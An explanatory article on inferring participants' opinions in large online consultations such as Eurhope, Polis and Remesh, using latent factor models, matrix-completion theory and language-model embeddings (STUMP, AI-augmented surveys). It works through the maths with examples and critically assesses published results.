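# Inferring Collective Preferences from Few Answers with Language Models and Latent Factor Models

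## Why most opinions have to be inferred

Preference inference predicts how people would answer questions they have not been asked, based on their answers to other questions and on other people's answers. Online consultations use it when thousands of participants write short statements about a public matter and vote on one another's statements, since no participant has time to vote on them all. Researchers have also proposed it for AI systems that act for large numbers of people. The methods discussed here combine a latent factor model, which picks up patterns of agreement between people, with a language model, which takes account of the wording of the statements.

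The Eurhope consultation illustrates the scale. Make.org, a French civic technology company, and JEF Europe, a federalist youth organisation, ran it from 9 May to 30 September 2023, according to Make.org's project page, *1.5 million voices have come together to build a Europe*. They asked people aged 15 to 35 in all 27 European Union countries, in 22 languages, for ideas for a Europe that could cope with future challenges. The published data set, *Citizens consultations*, preserves the original wording of the ideas, each at most 140 characters long. Proposals included transnational voting lists for European elections, a European army, and a television channel with cross-border news. One participant demanded the dismissal of Xavier Bettel, then prime minister of Luxembourg. Another asked for more attention to mental health and also complained about the character limit. Participants voted for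 or against one another's ideas, or cast a neutral vote. The organisers' *Final report of the online consultation* records 1,500,330 votes and 5,069 proposals, of which moderators approved 4,313.

### How the platforms collect votes

*'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) splits the work of such platforms into responding, evaluating and distilling. Participants answer an open question in their own words, rather than choosing from a fixed list of options as in an ordinary poll, and then evaluate some of the other answers. The software condenses the evaluations into a result, such as a list of the answers with the most support.

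Platforms differ in the kind of vote they ask for. On Polis, an open-source program from 2012, participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can continue for as long as they like, and some cast hundreds of votes or more (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). The order of statements is only partly random. According to *Comment Routing*, in the Computational Democracy Project's Polis documentation, a statement appears more often if it helps place participants on the map of opinion, seems likely to foster consensus, or is new.

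Remesh works more like a conversation. A moderator sends a question, everyone types a reply, and participants then spend a few minutes on two types of vote, one on whether they agree with a given reply and the other on which of two replies they prefer (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*). The system picks these votes at random, with equal numbers of each type. On All Our Ideas, an older platform, participants only choose between two options. This is good for ranking, but Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) note in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that such choices alone don't distinguish a participant who likes every option from one who dislikes them all.

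### A table with few entries

Put every participant in a row and every statement in a column, and each cell holds one person's opinion of one statement. This table is the opinion matrix. A statement is any short text with which a participant can agree or disagree (the developers of Polis call it a comment, Make.org a proposal, some researchers a perspective). An elicitation is one answer from one person, such as a single vote. Write N for the number of people, K for the number of statements and n for the number of answers collected. An invented consultation with N = 4, K = 4 and n = 8 might look like this:

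| | EU-wide voting lists | European army | More night trains | Tax on air travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | disagree | ? | agree |
| Ben | agree | ? | ? | agree |
| Carla | ? | agree | ? | disagree |
| David | ? | ? | agree | ? |

A reasonable guess is that Ben is against the army, because Ana is, and they agreed on the two statements they both voted on. Two matching votes are weak evidence, but matches across thousands of voters can be enough to make useful guesses. David's opinions are harder to guess because nobody else voted on the one statement he voted on. The wording of the statements may help, since someone who wants more night trains would perhaps also tax flying. That guess is risky, though, because Eurhope's organisers found that wide agreement on developing the railways weakened as soon as a proposal tied railways to restrictions on air travel.

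Software needs a proposal's wording in numerical form. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Eurhope contains more or less the same proposal for a European fiscal union in English and in Croatian. Few people will have voted on both versions, but a good multilingual model gives them similar embeddings, so votes on one can inform predictions about the other.

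The real table is far emptier than the invented one. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) count 54,421 participants, 4,366 statements and 892,273 votes in the Eurhope data. They leave out neutral votes, which explains at least part of the gap between their count and the organisers' total of 1.5 million. The table has about 237.6 million cells, and the votes they count fill 0.38% of them, or about 16 per participant. Even the organisers' total would fill only about 0.6%. At ten seconds a vote, each participant would need about twelve hours to vote on every statement.

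Recruiting more people does not help. If each person casts q votes, then n = qN, and the share of cells with an answer is

qN / NK = q / K.

N cancels out, so the share of the table that gets filled depends only on how many votes each person casts and how many statements there are, and more participants usually write more statements. In *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023) tested a live dialogue on 110 paid online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In four minutes per question, they collected an average of 136 replies and 1,537 agreement votes, enough to fill about a tenth of the table. With ten times as many people writing and voting at the same pace, the share would fall to about a hundredth. Konya, Turan and colleagues calculate that if every human being contributed one statement and then voted every ten seconds for a year without pause, they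 would fill 0.04% of the table.

### The problem in its 2022 form

Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, turned this shortage into an optimization problem: approximate the views of N people on K statements from as few answers n as possible. Their measure is data efficiency,

NK / n,

the number of cells estimated for each answer collected. It is simply the reciprocal of the share of cells with an answer. If everyone votes on everything, data efficiency is 1. In the invented table it is 16/8 = 2, and for Eurhope, if a model fills in every empty cell, it is about 266.

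Data efficiency does not measure accuracy. An organiser who collected a single vote and guessed the other 237 million cells of Eurhope would achieve the highest data efficiency possible. The ratio therefore has to be read alongside a measure of how good the guesses are, and the practical question is how many answers per person a given accuracy requires as a consultation grows. Konya and colleagues report that with STUMP, their model that joins a language model to a latent factor model, the number of answers per person can stay constant while N and K increase. Data efficiency equals K/q, so if q stays fixed, doubling the number of statements doubles data efficiency, which is useful only if the accuracy holds up.

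### Why they called it alignment

The phrase "multi-principal-agent" goes back to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer (the principal) has to find incentives for an employee (the agent), who has their own desires, to work for the employer's profit. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this problem to AI and attributes the whole difficulty to missing information, because anyone who could write down exactly what the principal wants could program it into an artificial agent. Training can also leave current systems with aims that nobody specified, so missing information is only part of the difficulty, but it is the part that elicitation addresses.

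With many principals, there are more preferences to learn, and the principals disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers a robot whose behaviour affects several people, and combines inferring their preferences with a method for weighing them against one another. Economists, social choice theorists and peacebuilders had worked for much longer on similar conflicts involving institutions instead of robots. Konya and colleagues therefore group governance, markets, conflict resolution and AI decision-making together. AI adds the difficulty of scale. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) point out that a legislature passes a few policies at a time, while a powerful AI agent might take millions of actions a minute, over a much wider range of matters. At that scale, K in the notation above becomes enormous.

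AI developers already do a version of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's responses, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements and score new responses. They then train the first model further to produce responses that score highly. The data fit the same table, with raters as rows and responses as columns, and nearly all the cells are empty. But an ordinary reward model gives each response a single score rather than a separate score for each rater.

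In this literature, "principal" has to be understood loosely, as a person or group on whose behalf an institution or an AI system acts. People who take part in a consultation have less power than the word usually implies. An employer can dismiss an employee, but the participants in Eurhope could not instruct the European Union to do anything, and the organisers promised only to share the results with institutions and politicians.

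### Predicting, estimating and deciding

Filling in the table, saying what the public wants, and deciding what ought to happen are different tasks. They are easy to confuse, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

Predicting a person's answer, such as whether Ben would support the army, means filling a single cell. Researchers can check these predictions by hiding some real votes from the model and counting how many it predicts correctly.

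Estimating a population's view concerns a whole column, usually summarized by the approval rate, the share of a population or group that agrees with a statement. Pollsters often estimate such shares from samples without predicting anyone's individual answer. A Eurhope statement drew 204 votes on average, and a random sample of that size would fix the approval rate to within about seven percentage points either way. Inference is still needed because 204 votes across 27 countries average fewer than eight per country, new statements have hardly any votes, and platforms do not always choose at random who sees which statement.

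Accurate predictions about individuals do not guarantee an accurate total. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement and a model knows nothing else about them. Its best guess for each person is "agree", which is right 60% of the time but makes the approval rate in the completed table 100%. Keeping a 60% probability for each person would avoid this error, but Lequeu and colleagues define the completed table as containing only agrees and disagrees. In tests on Eurhope and other consultations, they found serious distortions of this general kind.

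A statement's approval rate depends on whether neutral votes are counted. If 50% of votes are in favour, 10% against and 40% neutral, the approval rate is 83% without the neutral votes, which looks like a consensus, even though half the voters did not endorse the statement. The rate also depends on who votes. Eurhope's participants were volunteers, and the organisers adjusted the results to match the young population of Europe by age, gender, education and country. People who answer a consultation about Europe probably care more about Europe than those who don't, and this kind of adjustment cannot correct for that.

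To make a collective decision, a group needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual preferences into one collective ranking, choice or set of choices. Eurhope's organisers selected proposals with many votes and more than 65% in favour, and grouped them into 15 popular ideas under the title "Agenda of Hope". They listed 12 divisive ideas separately. A rule requiring majority support in every country could have produced a different agenda from the same votes. Ovadya leaves largely open what makes a response the "best". It might be the one with the most approval, or the one with approval across political divides. Konya, Turan and colleagues also take no firm position on the right rule. More votes would not settle which rule to use, because the disagreement is about how to weigh people's preferences against one another.

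Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warn against using any computed picture of the collective will for binding decisions, because preferences form partly while people are making a decision. They compare such a picture to a compass, which shows a direction but doesn't prescribe a route. Ovadya, who is much more hopeful about these platforms, concedes that a single round of responding and voting collects gut opinions, and that people may vote differently after they have heard the evidence and argued about it.

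## How latent factor models fill in missing opinions

A latent factor model uses arithmetic to make guesses like the one about Ben and the European army, for a table of any size. It gives each person and each statement a short list of numbers, all the same length, and predicts agreement from how well the person's list matches the statement's. A computer searches for the numbers that best fit the votes people have cast, without anyone deciding in advance what the numbers mean, and then uses them to predict the votes in the empty cells.

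### From two numbers to a probability

In the simplest version, of rank one, each list holds a single number. Suppose Ana's number is 1.2 and the number for EU-wide voting lists is 1.5. Multiplying them gives a score of 1.8. The logistic function, σ, turns any score s into a probability:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For a score of 1.8 this comes to 1 / (1 + 0.165), so Ana has about an 86% chance of agreeing. Someone whose number is −1.2 gets a score of −1.8 and a 14% chance. With more factors, the computer multiplies the person's list of numbers by the statement's, entry by entry, and adds the results, which is called the inner product. If Ana's list is (1.2, −0.5) and the statement's is (1.5, 2), the score is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 and her chance of agreeing drops to 69%.

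This rank-one model cannot represent a statement that nearly everyone likes, because people with opposite signs always get opposite predictions. The usual remedy is an intercept, an extra number for each statement that raises or lowers everybody's score. With an intercept of 1, Ana's chance of agreeing rises to 94% and her opposite's to 31%. Real consultations need this correction because most statements draw more agreement than disagreement. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that this was true of 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author.

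The computer finds the numbers by maximising the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to all the observed votes together. Empty cells are not included. Suppose, in the version without an intercept, that Ana votes against the voting lists. The predicted probability of that vote was only 0.14, so both numbers need correcting. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1, lowers Ana's number from 1.2 to 1.07 and the statement's from 1.5 to 1.40, which reduces the predicted probability of agreement from 0.86 to 0.82. The computer repeats such steps over all the votes, thousands of times. The new numbers change the model's predictions for Ana on every other statement and for every other person on this statement, which is how Ana's vote affects the prediction for Ben's empty cell.

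The size of the fitted numbers has to be limited. If the model already leans the right way on every vote a person has cast, larger numbers always fit those votes better, and the predictions drift towards certainty from only a handful of answers. The likelihood can also have several peaks, because the unknowns multiply each other, so the result can depend on the starting point. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, prove that under certain conditions a rough first estimate, refined row by row, starts ordinary gradient descent close enough to the right peak. The resulting error is within logarithmic factors of the smallest that any method could guarantee.

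### The same formula in parliaments

Political scientists reached nearly the same model by thinking about distances. Poole and Rosenthal laid the foundations in 1985, according to *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022), which names NOMINATE and its Bayesian counterpart IDEAL as the two popular models that grew out of their work. Each legislator has an ideal point θ on a line. Each bill has two positions on the same line, ζ for a yes vote and ψ for a no vote, and legislators prefer whichever is closer to them. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, a legislator's preference for yes over no is

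(θ − ψ)² − (θ − ζ)² = 2(ζ − ψ)θ + (ψ² − ζ²).

The θ² terms cancel, leaving a number for the legislator times a number for the bill, plus an intercept. Adding suitable random errors then gives the logistic function. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) notes that this is mathematically equivalent to the two-parameter logistic model of item response theory, a branch of statistics best known for its use in educational testing. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) calls the bill's multiplier its polarity and the intercept its popularity. When popularity is very high or very low, nearly everyone votes the same way and ideal points hardly affect the vote.

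The approach works well on legislators' votes. *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011) reports that spatial models fitted by maximum likelihood correctly predict over 80% of all votes in US history, though it also describes results in which one or two dimensions were not enough and at least five were usually needed. Legislators' votes are easier to predict than consultation answers because legislators vote on most bills, often under party discipline, so their table is nearly full and its patterns are strong.

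The votes in a parliament don't determine the name of its main dimension, although "left–right" is a natural choice. They don't fix the direction of the axis either, since −1.2 times −1.5 is 1.8, the same as 1.2 times 1.5. With two or more factors, many more sets of axes fit the votes equally well. Suppose a fitted model of Eurhope had one axis for European integration and another for climate policy. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, for people and statements alike, would make each new axis a mixture of the two without changing any prediction. Huang and Gu discuss ways of choosing one rotation, such as ordering the factors by strength or using varimax, which chooses axes so that each item depends on few factors. These methods need additional assumptions, and even an axis that comes out the same every time may not correspond to a value anyone would recognise as their own.

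### Why few answers can be enough

A table of rank r needs r numbers for each of N people and r for each of K statements. Of these, r² are redundant, because the factors can be rotated, stretched and mixed without changing any score. That leaves

r(N + K − r)

free numbers, a count that Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, give for square tables. Their opening example happens to be a survey with most of its questions unanswered. For 1,000 people, 1,000 statements and rank 5, a million cells depend on only 9,975 unknowns, about ten per person. If people and statements increase in proportion, the number of unknowns per person hardly changes. This makes it at least plausible that the number of answers per person could stay constant too, as Konya and colleagues reported.

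For Eurhope, a rank-5 model has 293,910 unknowns to estimate from the 892,273 votes that Lequeu and colleagues count. That is about three votes per unknown, which is not many when each vote is only a yes or a no. At rank 16, there would be more unknowns than votes.

Having fewer unknowns than answers does not guarantee that anyone can find them. Candès and Recht proved that for most tables of rank r it is possible to recover every cell exactly from about

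C · n^1.2 · r · log n

randomly chosen cells, where n here means the longer side of the table, C is a constant and r is not too large. Their method looks for the simplest table that matches the observed cells. Finding the table of lowest rank is computationally hopeless, so they minimise the nuclear norm instead. Any table can be broken down into independent patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The rank counts the patterns, while the nuclear norm adds up their strengths. Minimising that sum is a convex problem, without false solutions for the computer to get stuck in.

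Later results lowered the number of cells required. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) showed that any method needs on the order of nr log n cells, and that minimising the nuclear norm succeeds with not many more. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) gave a short proof that the number of unknowns times a squared logarithm is enough.

All of this assumes that the table has low rank, or nearly so, that its patterns are spread over many rows and columns, and that every cell has the same chance of being observed. Candès and Recht illustrate the second assumption with an extreme example, a table of zeros with a single 1 in the corner. Someone who sees a random 90% of the cells has a 10% chance of missing the 1, and would then have no reason to suspect it exists. In a consultation, the equivalent is a view that a few people hold about a few statements, which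 a model can easily miss. *A Max-Norm Constrained Minimization Approach to 1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2013) relaxes the third assumption for yes/no data, but does not cover cases where the chance of an answer depends on the opinion itself.

At the size of a real consultation, the theorems' bounds are also much higher than the parameter count suggests. For the table with 1,000 people and 1,000 statements, Candès and Tao's minimum is about 35 answers per person if the unstated constant is 1. The number Recht proves sufficient, again without its constant, is about 476 per person, nearly half the table. For a million people and a million statements, Recht's number falls to 0.2% of the table, but that is still about 1,900 answers per person. The theorems explain why inference is possible and how the need for data grows, but they do not show that 16 votes per person are enough.

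### When the answers are only yes or no

The theorems above assume that the observed cells contain exact numbers, but a vote records only whether someone agreed. In *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) worked out what can be recovered from such binary data, and they mention agree/disagree surveys as a possible use.

Their starting point is a paradox. If people agreed whenever their score was above zero, without any randomness, the problem would be unsolvable even with a full table, because scores of 0.1 and 10 would produce identical votes. Noise makes it solvable. Under the logistic model, a score of 0.1 leads to agreement about 52% of the time and a score of 10 almost always, so the mixture of votes among similar people on similar statements reveals how large the scores are. Davenport and colleagues find the scores by maximum likelihood, with limits on the nuclear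 norm and on the largest score. Once the number of votes n exceeds (N + K) log(NK), the average squared error of the scores is at most

C · √(r(N + K) / n).

Halving this bound takes four times as many votes. Eurhope would need about 1.13 million votes to meet the condition, somewhat more than it has, although a longer form of the bound covers smaller numbers of votes. C grows roughly exponentially with the largest score allowed, since near-unanimous votes contain little information about how strongly people feel. A consultation needs probabilities of agreement more than scores, and Davenport and colleagues prove a similar bound for these probabilities that doesn't depend on the largest score. Reducing answers to one bit may do surprisingly little harm. In a test on film ratings from 1 to 5, their method used only whether each rating was high or low and still did better than a standard method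 that used the original ratings.

Huang and Gu extend the theory by deriving confidence bands for the unanswered cells. They show that the number of answers needed per person grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size. But in the simplified form of their condition, that power is four times the rank. Even at rank one, a table of 1,000 people and 1,000 statements would require more than 2,000 answers per person. Their guarantee therefore applies only to much larger tables, and it also assumes that each cell is equally likely to be observed.

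### A model for live dialogues

Organisers need a measure of confidence for the tables they have. Matsuda (2026) observes in *Empirical Bayes 1-bit matrix completion* that existing methods for yes/no tables often require tedious tuning and have no natural way to express uncertainty. Bilich and colleagues addressed this problem in a paper they first wrote in 2019 and released in 2023. They intended their work for United Nations mediators, who would need results within minutes, while the participants were still online.

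Their model learns from both kinds of Remesh vote. Write mᵢⱼ for person i's score for reply j. The likelihood multiplies three kinds of terms:

- for each agreement, σ(mᵢⱼ + bᵢ)
- for each disagreement, 1 − σ(mᵢⱼ + bᵢ)
- for each choice of reply j over reply k, σ(mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ)

The number bᵢ represents a person's general readiness to agree. If a participant's scores for two replies are 1.0 and 0.2 and bᵢ is 0.5, the chance of agreeing with the higher-scoring reply is σ(1.5), or 82%, and the chance of preferring it to the other is σ(0.8), or 69%. The choice between two replies doesn't depend on bᵢ, so bᵢ can be estimated only from the agree and disagree votes.

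Bilich and colleagues require the nuclear norm of the whole table of scores to stay below a limit τ, rather than fixing the number of factors. Before any votes come in, they treat all tables within that limit as equally likely. Combining this prior with the likelihood gives a posterior distribution over possible tables, given the votes. Averaging σ(mᵢⱼ) over all participants gives the predicted approval rate of reply j, and the spread of that average across the posterior shows how uncertain the prediction is.

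This spread has no simple formula, so they compared two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the posterior to move through the space of possible tables, and in the long run it samples each region in proportion to its probability. Stochastic weight averaging is faster. It starts from the best-fitting table, continues gradient descent with deliberately large steps, and treats the tables it passes through as samples. Political scientists face a similar choice between thoroughness and speed. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) describes both a sampler for ideal points and a method that finds only their most probable values.

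The test used data from the 110 or so crowdworkers described in the previous section. The questions ranged from their favourite free-time activity to what Amazon could do to improve their experience on Mechanical Turk. Besides the agreement votes, the workers made an average of 1,453 pair choices per question. Bilich and colleagues split the data fifty times, fitting the model on 5% to 95% of it and predicting the held-back agreement votes. Accuracy rose with the number of answers and levelled off at 70 to 80% with about 15 answers per person, counting both votes and pair choices. At that point the standard deviation of the predicted approval rates was about 1.5 percentage points. The shortcut took around ten seconds, while full sampling took 38 to 194 times as long and its individual predictions were worse. With 15 or more answers per person, the two estimates of uncertainty differed by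 about 0.2 points on average, but with fewer than two, the shortcut greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

The 70 to 80% figure is hard to judge because the paper does not report how often the votes were positive. In Gelauff's Polis conversations, only 17% of votes on participants' own statements were disagreements. On data like that, a program that always answered "agree" would score high.

There is more reason to doubt the figure of 1.5 points. At 15 answers per person, each reply had received only about six agreement votes, and a percentage based on six votes has a standard deviation of around 20 points when opinion is evenly split. The extra precision has to come from pair choices, votes on other replies and the model's assumptions, and much of it comes from the assumptions. Reversing the sign of all of one person's scores leaves the nuclear norm unchanged, so the prior treats different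 people's scores for a reply as uncorrelated and centred on zero. Averaged over 110 people, this implies an approval rate of 50% for every reply before anyone has voted, with a standard deviation of at most 4.8 points. Approval rates for real replies vary far more than that. Bilich and colleagues checked their two estimates of uncertainty against each other, but not against approval rates measured by asking everyone, so they would have missed an error common to both. Even a correct figure would describe only the people in the dialogue, not the wider population they came from.

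### What Polis does instead

Polis fills its gaps much more simply. Small and colleagues explain that the software codes an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, then gives every empty cell the average of its column. In the invented table, Ana opposed the European army and Carla supported it, so the average is 0 and both Ben and David get a 0. That Ben votes like Ana makes no difference. (The real software would have dropped all four of them, since it leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.)

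The software then uses principal component analysis to reduce the table to two dimensions and draw the map of opinion. This amounts to fitting two latent factors to a table in which most cells may be averages. Gelauff's median conversation had 128 statements, and participants typically voted on about a quarter of them. People who vote little have rows of mostly averages, which pulls them towards the centre of the map. To compensate, the software multiplies each position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that participant p voted on. For a typical participant in that median conversation, this roughly doubles the distance from the centre.

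Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the participants into two to five groups. The result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived, because each update starts from the previous one. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone and matched Polis's reported number in 70 of 112 conversations.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, remarks that filling empty cells with averages may be considered crude, and that principal component analysis was not designed for yes/no data. Unlike more sophisticated estimates, averages leave the mean vote on every statement unchanged, but they cannot predict how one participant differs from another. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) inferred the missing votes in its experiments on Polis data by matrix factorization, the approach described above. Grossi's deeper objection,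 that filling in votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, applies to both methods.

### People and statements without votes

A latent factor model needs at least one vote from each person and on each statement. Candès and Recht point out that if an entire row is empty, no method can recover it from the other cells, even at rank one. Predicting for such a row or column is the cold-start problem. For newcomers who haven't voted, the model can only predict each statement's general popularity, so they all get the same predictions. For a statement without votes, the model can't estimate even popularity. The statement's numbers don't appear in the likelihood, so any values fit equally well, and a limit on the nuclear norm tends to push them to zero, which means a 50% chance of agreement for everyone.

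One vote may not help much either. At rank one, David's only vote, in favor of more night trains, suggests that his number and the statement's number have the same sign. But both could be positive or both negative, so we still can't tell whether he is more like Ana or Carla. At rank five, a newcomer's first vote provides only one piece of evidence about five unknown numbers.

Cold starts are common on open platforms. Gelauff found that in the median conversation, organisers had prepared only 17.6% of the statements before voting began. Most of the rest arrived during voting, and each started with an empty column or only the automatic vote that Polis records for its author. More votes on older statements cannot fill that column, but a new statement's wording is available as soon as someone submits it.

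## How a language model is joined to a latent factor model

STUMP computes a statement's latent factors from its wording, so it can make predictions about a statement before anyone has voted on it. Konya and colleagues report in their 2022 abstract that what the model learns can transfer across samples, contexts and languages. The abstract contains no formula, so the one below comes from Lequeu and colleagues, who reimplemented STUMP in 2026 to test it on Eurhope and other consultations. Their version leaves out the component that adapts the model to a statement's context.

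### From wording to factors

The model starts with an embedding of statement j, a list eⱼ of L numbers from a pretrained language model. A table of weights W, called a projection, turns these L numbers into P factors, each of which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Person i has a list uᵢ of P numbers, as in any latent factor model. The predicted probability that i agrees with j is

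σ(uᵢ · Wᵀeⱼ)

where Wᵀeⱼ is the statement's list of factors. The embedding stays fixed. Training adjusts only W, which all statements share, and the lists uᵢ, which start out random.

Suppose, unrealistically, that embeddings have three numbers and the model has one factor. The tax on air travel from the invented table has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), and W is (2, −1, 0.5), so the statement's factor is 1.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.9. If Ana's number is 1.2, her score is 2.28 and her chance of agreeing is 91%. Someone then submits "Make airlines pay for their emissions", which nobody has voted on yet. The language model gives it the embedding (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), so its factor is 1.65. Ana has an 88% chance of agreeing with it, and Carla, whose number is −1.2, has a 12% chance.

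A little algebra shows how a vote on one statement affects the others. Say person i votes on statement j, and write y for the vote (1 or 0), p for the probability the model had predicted, and η for the step size. One step of gradient descent on W changes the score of any person h on any statement m by

η (y − p) (uᵢ · uₕ) (eⱼ · eₘ)

The change is large if the prediction was badly wrong, the two people have similar numbers, and the two texts have similar embeddings. Ana's vote for the air travel tax therefore raises the predictions for people like her on similarly worded statements, and lowers them for people unlike her. A model that ignores wording, such as the one by Bilich and colleagues, can't use her vote to change its predictions for a statement that has no votes.

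### How many unknowns the wording saves

The previous section counted r(N + K − r) unknowns for an ordinary latent factor model. In STUMP, the embedding length L takes the place of the number of statements K:

P(N + L − P)

A new statement adds no unknowns. The table below compares the two models with five factors each, assuming an embedding of 768 numbers, a common length. The counts of people, statements and votes are from Lequeu and colleagues.

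| Consultation | People | Statements | Votes | Unknowns, ordinary model | Unknowns, STUMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurhope | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 293,910 | 275,920 |
| Right to assemble (Remesh) | 307 | 1,296 | 7,547 | 7,990 | 5,350 |
| Seattle minimum wage (Polis) | 339 | 54 | 2,995 | 1,940 | 5,510 |

For Eurhope, STUMP has only 6% fewer unknowns than the ordinary model, because nearly all the unknowns describe participants. With ten times as many statements and the same participants, the ordinary model would need another 196,470 unknowns, while STUMP would need no more. In the Remesh dialogue, which has about six votes per statement, the ordinary model has more unknowns than votes, while STUMP has fewer.

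In the Seattle conversation, STUMP is the larger model, and it is even more flexible than its parameter count suggests. When there are fewer statements than numbers in an embedding, some W can almost always reproduce any set of factors exactly, so the formula alone doesn't force similar texts to have similar factors. The wording then matters only because each training step shifts the factors of similar texts in similar ways, and because training stops before W has fitted all the noise in the votes. Lequeu and colleagues trained for at most 400 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on held-back votes. Most Polis conversations probably have fewer statements than numbers in an embedding, since Gelauff's median conversation had 128 statements.

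Each participant still adds P unknowns, which can be estimated only from that participant's own votes. The parameter count therefore gives no reason to expect larger consultations to need fewer answers per person.

### New questions, languages and people

On Remesh, participants reply to a question, and many replies make no sense without it. When Konya and colleagues asked Americans in 2023 how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus, one reply was "Only information provided by the AMA". The same words would express a different opinion if the question were who should set doctors' fees. According to a footnote by Lequeu and colleagues, the original STUMP also learns a projection specific to the context, which on Remesh is presumably the question. They removed it because only their Remesh data include such contexts. Their version therefore makes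 the same prediction for a given person and reply, whatever the question was.

Transfer between languages depends on how well the language model matches translations. Lequeu and colleagues used LaBSE, a multilingual model, and found that prediction quality on Eurhope varied by language.

STUMP helps less with new participants. Someone who hasn't voted keeps their random starting numbers, so the predictions for them are arbitrary. Lequeu and colleagues tried starting each person from the embeddings of the statements they had voted on, but this did not improve performance. Reusing W from an earlier consultation can help. Once W is fixed, estimating a newcomer's P numbers is an ordinary logistic regression, which avoids the problem of multiple peaks. But the old W is useful only if the same features of a text divide the new participants. For example, opinions on nuclear power may follow the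 left–right divide in one country but not in another.

### A model for half a century of surveys

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) combines a language model with survey answers in a more elaborate way. Its data come from the General Social Survey, which has asked representative samples of Americans about their opinions since 1972. The data, with answers reduced to positive or negative, cover 68,846 respondents, 3,699 questions and 33 rounds of the survey. Each round has new respondents and drops many of the old questions, so the table of answers has large empty blocks as well as scattered gaps.

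The model uses three lists of 50 numbers, one each for the question, the respondent and the year. The question's list comes from Alpaca-7B, a language model whose own weights stay frozen, by way of a small projection like STUMP's W. The lists for respondents and years start out random, and training adjusts them. The software joins the three lists into a single list x₀ of 150 numbers and passes it through three "cross layers":

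xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and Wₗ and bₗ are learned weights. Each layer multiplies by the original list again, so three layers can form products of up to four numbers. STUMP only multiplies one of a person's numbers by one of a statement's. The larger products allow for combinations such as a conservative respondent, a question on vaccine mandates and a pandemic year. Three more layers then turn the result into a probability.

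Kim and Lee tested the model on three tasks, hiding a tenth of the data at a time. They measured accuracy for individuals with the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive answer higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Task | What they hid | AUC | Survey percentages predicted to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | single answers | 0.868 | 91.9% |
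| Missing years | all answers to a question in a given year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Unasked questions | all answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

An unasked question is like a new statement in a consultation, because nobody has responded to it yet. The AUC of 0.701 is well above chance, but the model missed the actual percentage by more than five points about five times out of six. The test was also fairly easy, because Kim and Lee chose the hidden questions at random, and questions closely related to them often stayed in the training data. They caution that the result doesn't show how well the model would do on a topic the survey has never covered, such as attitudes to K-pop.

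The wording helps least where there are already answers to the question. For missing answers, matrix factorization without any text reached an AUC of 0.856, almost as good as the full model. For missing years the gap was wider, 0.807 against 0.862. Kim and Lee also added text to matrix factorization, which makes it more like STUMP, but this didn't help. For missing years the AUC was 0.723 with embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a smaller language model, and 0.728 without them, while the full model scored 0.829. The 0.728 and 0.829 are both lower than the matching figures in the main comparison. Kim and Lee suggest that the simpler versions do worse because they lack the attention layers with which large language models process text. But Sentence-BERT has attention layers too, so the size of the language model or the cross layers may be a better explanation. Size does seem to matter for unasked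 questions, where replacing Alpaca-7B with the much smaller RoBERTa-large lowered the AUC from 0.701 to 0.573.

In another test, they shuffled the question embeddings so that each question received another question's numbers, and the AUC for missing years fell from 0.857 to 0.509. This drop isn't strong evidence for the value of wording, because the embedding is also the only thing that identifies the question to the model. Shuffling arbitrary ID numbers would have caused a similar drop.

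The model's predictions for missing years agree with outside polls almost as closely as the General Social Survey's own results do. Kim and Lee matched questions from the survey with polls by other organisations in the Roper Center's archive. When both sources included the same question in the same year, their percentages had a rank correlation of 0.82. For years in which the survey did not include the question, the correlation between the model's predictions and the polls was 0.79. A simple trend line fitted separately to each question had a slightly smaller average error than the model, 3.0 points against 3.8, but a trend line needs at least two years of data, and 60% of the questions appear in only one. For questions with a single year in the training data, the model's average error was 5.1 points.

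Predictions were less accurate for racial minorities, political independents and people with less education or income. Matrix factorization without text had similar gaps, which suggests the language model did not cause most of them. Kim and Lee think these groups' opinions follow a common pattern less closely. Their model also underestimates how much people within the same demographic group differ.

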